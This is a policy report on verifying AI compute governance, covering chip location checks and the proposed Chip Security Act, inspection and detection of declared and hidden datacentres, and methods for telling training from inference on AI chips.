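CSET's September 2026 study assessed five categories of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation mechanisms. The last category includes GPS, network surroundings and pings. CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that all the others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

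CSET compared the two methods that passed, physical inspections and a ping-based system, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than the ping-based system. The ranking therefore held across the assumptions CSET varied, but a simulation cannot measure how often real smugglers would defeat a ping-based system.

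CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says that their significant shortcomings "have received insufficient attention to date". Feldgoise said that nobody can know how much smuggling the added costs would deter. CSET wants inspectors to follow up the leads.

It also recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after the chip changes hands several times. That could be the chip designers, trusted third parties, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. A third party certified by BIS should operate the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first, and have BIS consider a mandate after a testing period.

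### Is it feasible, and is it a backdoor?

The US chip industry has opposed mandatory tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored them, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

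The two statements are less contradictory than they seem, because a method can be feasible and still untested. Transformer reported a successful demonstration on H100s, with Google cloud servers as landmarks. A demonstration with a cooperative owner shows that the method works, but is little evidence of how it would hold up against smugglers.

Cost is a weaker objection. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer, also citing IAPS, reported that 100 to 500 new landmark servers would be needed at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The estimates differ, but even the highest is only about 60 cents a year for each of the 20.2 million frontier chips. Investigating the chips that don't respond would cost more.

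Nvidia has also developed its own technology, Fleet Intelligence. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had deployed it to help detect and prevent smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. He did not say there how many chips the technology covers, how often it misses a diverted chip or whether outsiders have tested it, so a regulator could not yet rely on it as verification.

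China's objection is about control. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, and Nvidia replied that they contained no kill switches or backdoors. When US lawmakers moved to add chip measures to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

A ping-based check does not need a kill switch or access to the data a chip is processing. Foreign owners' concern about a kill switch is still understandable, because a later software update could add one. IAPS lists "region locking", which disables a chip whose location cannot be verified, among the actions regulators could take with location data. The owner would at least need to be able to inspect the software and control when it changes. If the check were part of a treaty, both sides would also have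 to trust the landmarks, which probably means running them jointly.

### The Chip Security Act

The proposed US Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues introduced the House bill on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Huizenga then offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

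Under the June text, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export to a foreign country or transfer within one. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce can choose from options including periodic on-site audits, ping-based checks and periodic written assurances from a US-headquartered or otherwise reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. The bill calls these assurances "attestations", although they come from a company rather than the hardware. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

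| Time after enactment | What Commerce must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms |
| 2 years | Report on possible improvements, then repeat this annually for three years |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment of improvements | Require improved mechanisms, if it considers them appropriate |

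If the Chip Security Act became law in December 2026, its first requirements would be due by December 2027, and improvements found in the first assessment might not become compulsory until about December 2030. The May 2025 version gave the Commerce Department only 180 days to introduce the first mechanisms, as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, giving owners time to move incriminating items off-site.

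The June text has other gaps. It allows Commerce to keep a registry of exported chips and their users but does not require one. It exempts chips inside the United States. A chip already abroad needs no new mechanism while it stays with the same owner in the same place, although Commerce may still verify its ownership and location. The text does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so the early checks would probably depend on keys already in the chips.

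In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says it explicitly forbids kill switches. The June text says only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require features that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. The lack of a ban would matter to a foreign buyer worried about future US policy.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten extra full-time staff under the committee's version of the bill, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not mention staff to investigate chips that fail a location check, and ten people would struggle to investigate even a few thousand failures.

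By early December 2026 the measure was close to a vote. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which runs to more than 4,000 pages and would require businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) criticised putting the measure in the defence bill because this left little room to debate a new kind of export control.

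### What happens if the keys fail

A ping-based check shows only where the key is. If an owner extracted a chip's key and put it in another device, that device could answer from Malaysia with a valid signature and correct timing while the chip ran in China. Tee and Happel propose their hardware fingerprints because an adversary with physical access may be able to extract the keys that current methods rely on.

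Smugglers have that access, and they can keep a chip for years. Academic researchers have recovered attestation keys from commercial server processors on machines in their possession. The threat to chip tracking depends on how much such an attack costs per chip. At the $30,000 price assumed earlier, an attack that cost $1,000 per chip would add about 3% to a smuggler's expenses and deter almost nobody. If every chip needed weeks in a specialist laboratory, smuggling 450,000 of them would be impractical. An independent attack test should therefore report the cost of extracting the hundredth key as well as the first.

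A weakness in the mathematics behind the signatures would be worse, because an attacker might be able to calculate private keys from public ones for every chip that used the same algorithm, without touching the chips. Software updates would not always help, because a chip typically checks its start-up software using code that the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the silicon.

A chip that can switch to a new signature algorithm has to do so while its old signature is still trustworthy. The chip has to register a new public key, and it proves that the key is its own by signing it with the old one. Once the old signature is no longer trustworthy, someone would have to visit each chip and confirm its identity in person.

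The newer US post-quantum signature standards are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. New chips intended for verification should support these standards. If existing chips can switch to them, their owners should register new keys before the old signatures become unsafe.

### Conditions for including chips in a regime

Claims about a chip's identity are closer to being ready for verification than claims about its ownership or location. Regulators can already use signed challenges for companies whose main motive for cheating is to avoid paperwork, provided that the designer has certified a key for each chip and the verifier has the list. Before rival states rely on these challenges, an independent team should have tried to extract keys from each chip model in use and published the cost. Inspectors would also need a second way to recognise a chip, such as a tested hardware fingerprint,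 and a plan for replacing the signature algorithm.

Verifying the number of chips in a country or the whole world requires much more than verifying the number in one building. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared hall today if they have access and can challenge a random sample to prove that they are genuine. To verify a limit on a country's total stock, every major manufacturer, including those in China, would have to report its output, and someone would have to witness the destruction of chips that leave the count. Chips made before the registry began would need a separate inventory, which would be incomplete at first because Epoch AI has not traced 4.5 million of them to an owner.

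Location claims should be no more precise than the method allows. Physical inspection can confirm today that a chip is in a particular rack. Ping-based checks are better suited to showing that a chip is outside a particular country, and they could support export controls within about a year if enough landmarks are in place. The export-control rule should set the longest acceptable response delay for each site, based on its distance from the nearest restricted territory. It should also set how long a chip may go without responding before inspectors visit, and fund enough inspectors.

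## Datacentres: declared sites and hidden sites

Most entries in a chip registry would list a datacentre as the chip's location. A verifier may want to confirm that a declared datacentre holds what its owner says, or that no undeclared datacentre exists. Inspectors with access can already check declared sites, but the methods for finding undeclared ones work well only on large sites that nobody has tried to hide.

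### What counts as a datacentre

Baker and colleagues use "cluster" for a group of AI computing equipment and "datacentre" for the facility that houses one or more clusters. A legal definition has to cover both the building, which inspectors can visit and satellites can photograph, and the cluster, which determines what the site can do. It should specify computing capacity, power and interconnection (how quickly the chips can exchange data). Interconnection matters because chips with fast enough links can train one model together.

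Analysts usually give datacentre capacity in H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts (MW). Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW for the chips alone and 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network. Chips also improve, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 after three years of upgrades. A rule should therefore set its limit in computing capacity and use power only as evidence of that capacity.

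Suppose a rule applies to datacentres with at least 10,000 H100s, and a company puts 6,000 in each of two buildings 8 km apart. Epoch AI, which catalogues large AI datacentres, would count the two buildings as one datacentre because it groups AI buildings that share an owner or operator and stand less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. Under that definition, the rule would apply to this campus, but not to buildings of this size scattered across a country. Scher and Thiergart consider 100,000 H100s split into 20 sites of 5,000. They argue that a state could easily afford this split even if it made training 30% more expensive. Google had already trained its early Gemini models across several datacentres.

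A definition based on the type of building would miss 1,000 H100s on one floor of an office block. It would also cover a lot of irrelevant equipment. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of datacentre power went to computing other than AI. A better definition would count AI chips in any kind of building if one operator controls them or if their links are fast enough to train a model together. It would apply once their combined capacity passed the limit.

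### How to inspect a declared site

A basic inspection regime, assembled from proposals by Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Wasil and colleagues, could work like this:

1. **Declaration.** The operator gives the site's address, floor plans and power supply, and lists every AI chip by type and serial number.
2. **Count.** Inspectors walk through every room, count the chips and compare the total with the list.
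3. **Identity check.** Inspectors choose chips at random and confirm that they are the ones on the list.
4. **Seals.** Inspectors put numbered, tamper-evident seals on server racks and stores of spare parts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the same with nuclear material, so that a broken or replaced seal reveals that someone has had access.
5. **Cameras.** Tamper-evident cameras watch the racks and exits between visits, and inspectors check the recordings on site.
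6. **Power records.** Inspectors compare the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should need.

None of this requires new technology, only physical access, as MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's research points out. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development.)

Inspectors need to walk through the whole datacentre because the operator may have left a room off the plans. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing another IAEA practice, design information verification, in which inspectors compare a facility with its plans, including during construction, when unfinished walls make a hidden room easier to find.

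Power records can expose a large discrepancy between the chips a site declares and the chips it runs. At Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, a site with 10,000 would draw about 12 MW at full load. If the meter reads 18 MW, the operator has to explain another 6 MW, enough for 5,000 more chips. Smaller discrepancies are harder to interpret because datacentres rarely run at full load, and Epoch AI puts their average consumption at 60–80% of capacity. An average of 9.6 MW could mean 10,000 chips running at 80% of full load or about 13,300 running at 60%.

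Analysts can also estimate a site's size without entering it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes identifying cooling units in satellite images, counting and measuring their fans, and calculating how much heat they can remove. For a Google building in Omaha, this gave 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. For a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building that size. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power use to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to cast doubt on a declaration that omits half of a site's capacity, but not on one that omits a tenth.

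The number of visits could constrain verification more than the technology does. The New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would need more than five years to visit each of the 96 datacentres in Epoch AI's catalogue once. Wasil and colleagues point to two precedents for closer supervision. The earlier START I treaty allowed continuous monitoring at certain facilities, and the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban can carry out "challenge inspections" at short notice when it suspects a violation.

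Inspectors' access would be most contentious at sites that run a government's classified networks. Scher and Thiergart prefer rules for AI chips rather than for every medium or large datacentre, because inspectors could then stay out of most of the sensitive sites. Even a perfect inspection of the hardware would not show what the chips were computing, so checking that requires separate methods.

### Why a site of 10,000 chips matters

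An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would then perform

10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second

and would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in

10^25 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The run could be even faster, because Epoch AI believes that most frontier training uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed here. Yet this site would have less than 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and is the largest AI datacentre in Epoch AI's catalogue.

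Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the outward signs of a datacentre fade as it gets smaller. The table combines their descriptions with training times derived from the calculation above.

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on so small a building |
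| 1,000 | 1 MW | 9.5 months | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

The clearest sign of a hidden datacentre is cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building stands out. A site with a tenth of that capacity doesn't need towers, and its chillers look like those of many other businesses.

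Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. At least one treaty proposal would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, which are far too small for satellites to detect.

### The evidence on satellites and power use

The figure of 10,000 rests largely on one test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise datacentres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it detected every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

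Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate. A classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

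Electricity use is another clue, because a datacentre draws a large, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utilities can see a 10 MW load, but it could also belong to a paper mill, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. A 0.1 MW load could belong to any of millions of ordinary businesses. Verifiers also need the utility's cooperation, which a hostile state could block, and a site that generates its own electricity may not appear in the utility's records.

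Wasil and colleagues considered infrared imaging particularly promising, because computing equipment gives off heat that is hard to mask. However, Teague and colleagues found that infrared sensors would be unlikely to detect a working underwater datacentre except in shallow, calm water, because the sea disperses the heat.

### What Epoch AI's catalogue covers

Epoch AI has carried out a large public search for AI datacentres. Its catalogue lists 96 sites with a combined power capacity for computing of 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

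Analysts usually begin the search for a datacentre with a news report, a company announcement or an existing database. They then look in satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, and search local permits for details. For example, after press reports that Amazon had datacentres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI scanned images of the county and found newly cleared land and buildings. It confirmed that they were Amazon's by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

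This is good evidence that outsiders can find and measure large sites whose owners are not hiding them. It is much weaker evidence that they can find hidden ones, because a secret project would issue no press release and might file no public permit. The owners of the 54% that Epoch AI does not cover have not necessarily concealed it, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, covers the United States best and mostly includes datacentres that began operating in 2024 or later.

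Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 MW could be missing, and that together they could hold significant computing capacity. Some larger buildings are also hard to recognise. Amazon's standard datacentre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space.

### Chips without a known owner

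A verifier can also start from the total number of chips and work out how many are unaccounted for. Epoch AI has traced all but about 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China without naming the owners. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a very high one, since a million chips could fill 100 sites of 10,000. The gap partly reflects smuggling, not just incomplete records. By Epoch AI's count, public allegations of diverted or missing chips covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations,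 but Epoch AI is almost certain that the true amount smuggled into China is higher.

A verifier who knows who owns a chip may not know where it is, but can ask the owner. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If these five companies declared all their sites and inspectors confirmed the contents, verifiers could concentrate their search for hidden sites on the other 29%.

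### Sites that someone has concealed

Koopmanschap and Barten's results for large sites do not hold if the owner conceals the site. They think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They say concealment has not been studied enough, so this range is a judgement rather than a measured limit.

Teague and colleagues studied the seabed in detail as a hiding place for datacentres. They found that powering and cooling 100,000 H100s underwater would be feasible but maintaining them would be very hard. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often have to unplug, clean or replace network parts by hand, which they cannot do inside a sealed capsule.

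Scale is another obstacle. A full-size underwater capsule that Microsoft tested off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 used 240 kilowatts, so a 150 MW cluster would need about 625 of them. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships could lay the power cables. Satellites and ship-tracking data would therefore be more likely to reveal the construction than the finished site. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to hide a datacentre underground or disguise it as another industrial building. They did not measure how easily a verifier could detect an underground or disguised site.

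Splitting a cluster into many small sites would make each one harder to find. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide sites of 5,000 chips if it could get the chips. They recommend searching for secret datacentres, but they would not make a treaty depend on finding them and would put more effort into tracking chips from the factory.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more optimistic, concluding that a combination of methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. But it assumes that an international agreement has already moved chips into monitored facilities, leaving an evader with far fewer to hide. Its conclusion therefore gives little reassurance while perhaps a million chips are unaccounted for.

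### What people can reveal

Anyone who helps build, supply or run a hidden datacentre might disclose it. Baker and colleagues examine whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They consider all three well established in other fields, but rate the effectiveness of each as "unclear".

A whistleblower programme would let employees see some of what their employer had told the verifier, so that they could recognise a false statement. It could also offer anonymity, rewards and regular in-person meetings with inspectors. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties resulting from their information. In one case, three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. Reporting a secret state project is much more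 dangerous than reporting a bank, so the case is weak evidence of how many people would come forward.

A violation is much more likely to be reported when more insiders know about it. If each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 95% for 300 people but only 26% for 30. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its early Gemini models. However, a state running a secret project would choose a small, loyal group and watch its members closely, so there would be fewer insiders and each would be less likely to talk. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people needed for AI development.

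Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody intends to report it, because people who are lying may contradict one another. The two sides can agree in advance on a narrow list of questions to protect trade secrets, but staff can then rehearse their answers more easily.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, break into computer networks and intercept communications without the suspected state's permission. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intercepting a training cluster's traffic from outside is of limited use because most of it stays inside the cluster. Sensors that pick up vibration from cooling equipment could help confirm an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are unsuitable for searching a whole country. Other governments may also doubt an accusation if an intelligence agency cannot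 reveal its source.

The detection rate of these methods can't be calculated, because violations that stayed secret are missing from the record. Combining methods should still help. If satellites, power records and informants each had a 50% chance of finding a site, and their failures were independent, at least one would find it 87.5% of the time. The real figure would be lower if a state prepared against all three at once, because their failures would be more likely to coincide.

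### Conditions for including datacentres in a regime

A regime can already rely on claims about declared sites if inspectors have access to every room, a complete list of chips, the building plans and the electricity records. The parties should agree beforehand on where cameras and seals may go, how to handle classified sites and what happens when a count does not match. They also need enough inspectors. Visiting each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue every three months would take 384 visits a year, about 21 times as many as New START provided for. The capacity limit should apply to linked or jointly controlled sites combined, so that an operator cannot avoid it by splitting up a cluster.

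A claim that no undeclared site exists should state a minimum size. At present, open methods can support the claim that a region has no unconcealed site above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and even that claim needs a larger test than Clymer's. An independent team should search for known sites, some of them disguised, and publish its misses and false alarms for each site size. To show with 95% confidence that a method finds at least 95% of sites of a given kind, the team would have to find all 59 of 59 test sites of that kind.

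Before treaty members assume there are no hidden sites, they should also know where nearly all the chips are. If a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would be a serious violation, a million unaccounted-for chips is 100 times too many. The treaty should give inspectors the right to visit a suspected site at short notice, and protect and reward people who report one. Inspectors would have to arrive within days, because a site with 10,000 H100s could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in about a month.

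## Workloads: what the chips are computing

An inspector who has counted every H100 in a datacentre still does not know what the chips are doing. They could be training a new model, running a chatbot for the public or simulating the climate, and the owner can switch between these without changing the hardware. Verifying compliance with a treaty that limits training, or a law that lets companies deploy only approved models, therefore requires evidence about workloads as well as chips and buildings.

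The more precise a claim about a workload is, the more the verifier has to rule out:

| Claim | A rule it could support | What the verifier must rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are off | A temporary shutdown of a cluster | Any significant computing |
| Inference only | A halt to training while existing services continue | Training of any kind |
| This declared model only | Deployment only after approved safety tests | Any other model, including an altered copy |
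| Exactly this job | Training that follows agreed code and data | Any difference between the declared job and the real one |

Even if the "inference only" claim is true, the chips can still generate training data for a model trained on other chips, so a rule against AI development would have to cover that use separately.

### Chips that are switched off

This check needs little more than a power meter. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s draw about 12 MW at full load, while a site that has shut down needs only a little power for lighting, security and storage. If the meter reads 120 kW, the owner could still be running 100 of the chips, but they would take six to eight years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, depending on how efficiently they ran. Inspectors can reduce the number of chips that could run unnoticed by metering each rack and sealing its power connection.

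### Telling training from inference

Training leaves a physical trace because the chip's power draw briefly drops each time it updates the model's weights. An update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip does less arithmetic and draws less power.

Classifiers look for patterns like this. The 95% accuracy mentioned earlier was measured in cooperative settings. In April 2026 Ansari found no systematic tests on disguised workloads, but two studies have since run them.

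*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. None of these readings reveals the model or its data. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine kinds of GPU, from a laptop GPU to the B200. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at identifying whether a chip was training a model. It missed about 1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other activity as training.

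They then attacked the classifier over five rounds, using 20 families of disguise. After retraining on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught it every time. Its accuracy averaged 92.2% on families it had never seen, but it caught only about 43% of cases in the hardest family, a light form of fine-tuning designed by attackers who had studied how the classifier worked. It did better when disguised training was spread over several chips, detecting at least 99.6% of cases, although the largest test used only eight chips.

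Training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove this difference. But a verifier can use it only if they know how many tokens the chip processed, because a busy chip could draw the same power during training as during inference and process fewer tokens.

False alarms are another difficulty. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, classifying the workload on each of 20,000 chips once a day would produce about 600 false alarms daily. A stricter threshold would reduce them but miss more training.

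The readings also pass through software that the chips' owner controls, so an owner could invent values or replay a recording of honest work. The method therefore suits a cloud provider monitoring its customers. A verifier could use it on an owner it doesn't trust only if the chips protected and signed their readings, which would take new security engineering.

The verifier can avoid this problem by using its own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

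Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. When tested on a disguise it had not seen, the classifier caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four, but only 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the power drop during a weight update raised this to at least 98%. However, they designed the rule for that disguise, so the result is weaker evidence that it would work on a new one. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, so a run with longer gaps between updates would need longer recordings.

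Another option is to make large-scale training impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate. Chips that train a model together must exchange their updates. For the earlier example model, with 400 billion parameters, one full set of updates at two bytes per parameter is 800 gigabytes. Sending it over a single link limited to 1 gigabyte per second would take more than 13 minutes. Answering users mostly requires sending text, which is far less data.

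*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* found in experiments on AI chips that limiting the connections between chips affects training and inference differently. But these limits do not prevent training within a group of chips that has fast internal links, and developers are learning to train with less communication between chips. Ansari notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

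### Evidence from inside the chip

A chip could count its own operations. The cheapest approach is to use the counters that H100s already have for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Ansari considers this the weakest option against cheating, because the counters are meant for debugging and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them.

A more secure design would require a new chip with thousands of small security blocks spread across it. Each block would count down a usage allowance as the chip worked and stop part of the chip when the allowance ran out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

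Neither design would show what the operations were for, and someone would have to add up the counts from thousands of chips without missing any or counting the same work twice.

Confidential computing gives more information about the job itself. For a small job, the operator could use it to show that a chip had loaded an approved program and a model with the registered hash.

Large jobs are harder to verify. Ansari reported in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support workloads spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had indicated that it would. Ansari relied on a 2025 source, so newer hardware may support them. Frontier training uses thousands of chips, so a regulator should ask the supplier how many linked chips one attestation can cover and test it at that size. Like location checks, the attestation also depends on keys that an owner may be able to extract.

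The most ambitious on-site proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It puts a "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. All the chip's instructions and data pass through this second processor, which can count operations, hash the training data and check the job against a set of rules. If someone breaks into the enclosure, it erases the secrets stored inside and can permanently disable the chip.

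In principle, a FlexHEG could support all four claims in the table. But its designers expect high physical security to take several years, and early versions may have to support simpler rules. Ansari also points out that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through another processor.

### Taps and power accounting

Network taps gather evidence from the cables. The most accessible place for one is the connection between a datacentre and the outside world, which carries users' requests and the model's answers. Taps can also go on the links between chips, which carry training traffic, but they miss any traffic that doesn't cross the tapped links. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, gives the example of taps between racks, which capture all the computing traffic except what stays inside a rack.

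For inference, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes drawing a tapped boundary around each group of a few hundred chips. Each group can run a large model by itself, so the heaviest traffic stays inside the boundary. Training would need a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on much faster links. Amodo is still studying whether passive splitters, which divert some of the light from a fibre, can work at those speeds.

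Taps record what crossed the boundary, and power meters help the verifier check whether that explains all the work the chips did. Baker and colleagues suggest adding up the computing needed for the declared jobs and comparing it with an estimate from power use and other physical measurements. This comparison depends on how efficiently the chips ran, which is hard to know. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run in the earlier example took 20,000 H100s 42 days at half their peak speed. If the developer claimed to have reached only 40% of peak, the same run would appear to need almost 53 days, leaving enough time for a hidden job of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The verifier therefore needs its own estimate of how efficiently a job could run.

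A hidden job also needs memory. The verifier can fill a machine with random data, then request randomly chosen pieces of it with a tight deadline. If the machine returns them correctly and could not have fetched them from elsewhere in time, it had no room to store anything else. Cankaya estimates that wiping memory this way would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for its solid-state drives. Experiments are at an early stage.

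### One full check

To verify the most precise claims, Cankaya combines taps with re-execution, which means running a sample of the declared work again. A check on a chatbot's answers would work like this:

1. **Commit.** A tap hashes all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of chips and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter gives the prover an identical copy, so the prover can confirm that nothing else has leaked.
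2. **Declare.** The prover keeps the original traffic and lists which hashes belong to which job.
3. **Sample.** The verifier chooses some hashes at random, after the prover has committed to them.
4. **Supply the data.** The prover sends the matching traffic, the model and the technical settings to a sealed cluster inside its own datacentre.
5. **Re-execute.** Separate computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the hashes and run the job again.
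6. **Release.** If the computers agree, the cluster releases a yes or no. For a "no", it can also identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If the model gives one answer of 120 tokens and another of 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To check that hash, the cluster has to reconstruct the same 150 packets, so the prover has to supply both prompts and both answers.

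The fast chips that repeat the calculation don't have to be trustworthy. A much simpler device gives them the inputs but withholds the answer the prover declared, then compares their answer with the declared one. A compromised chip therefore can't copy the declared answer and has to do the calculation to match it.

The check can fail in three ways. If the prover cannot produce data that matches the hash, the check fails outright. If the re-execution gives a different result, the declaration may be false or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the trusted computers disagree with one another, nothing leaves the sealed cluster until someone investigates. A malicious device could use deliberate faults to send information one bit at a time, so both sides have to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

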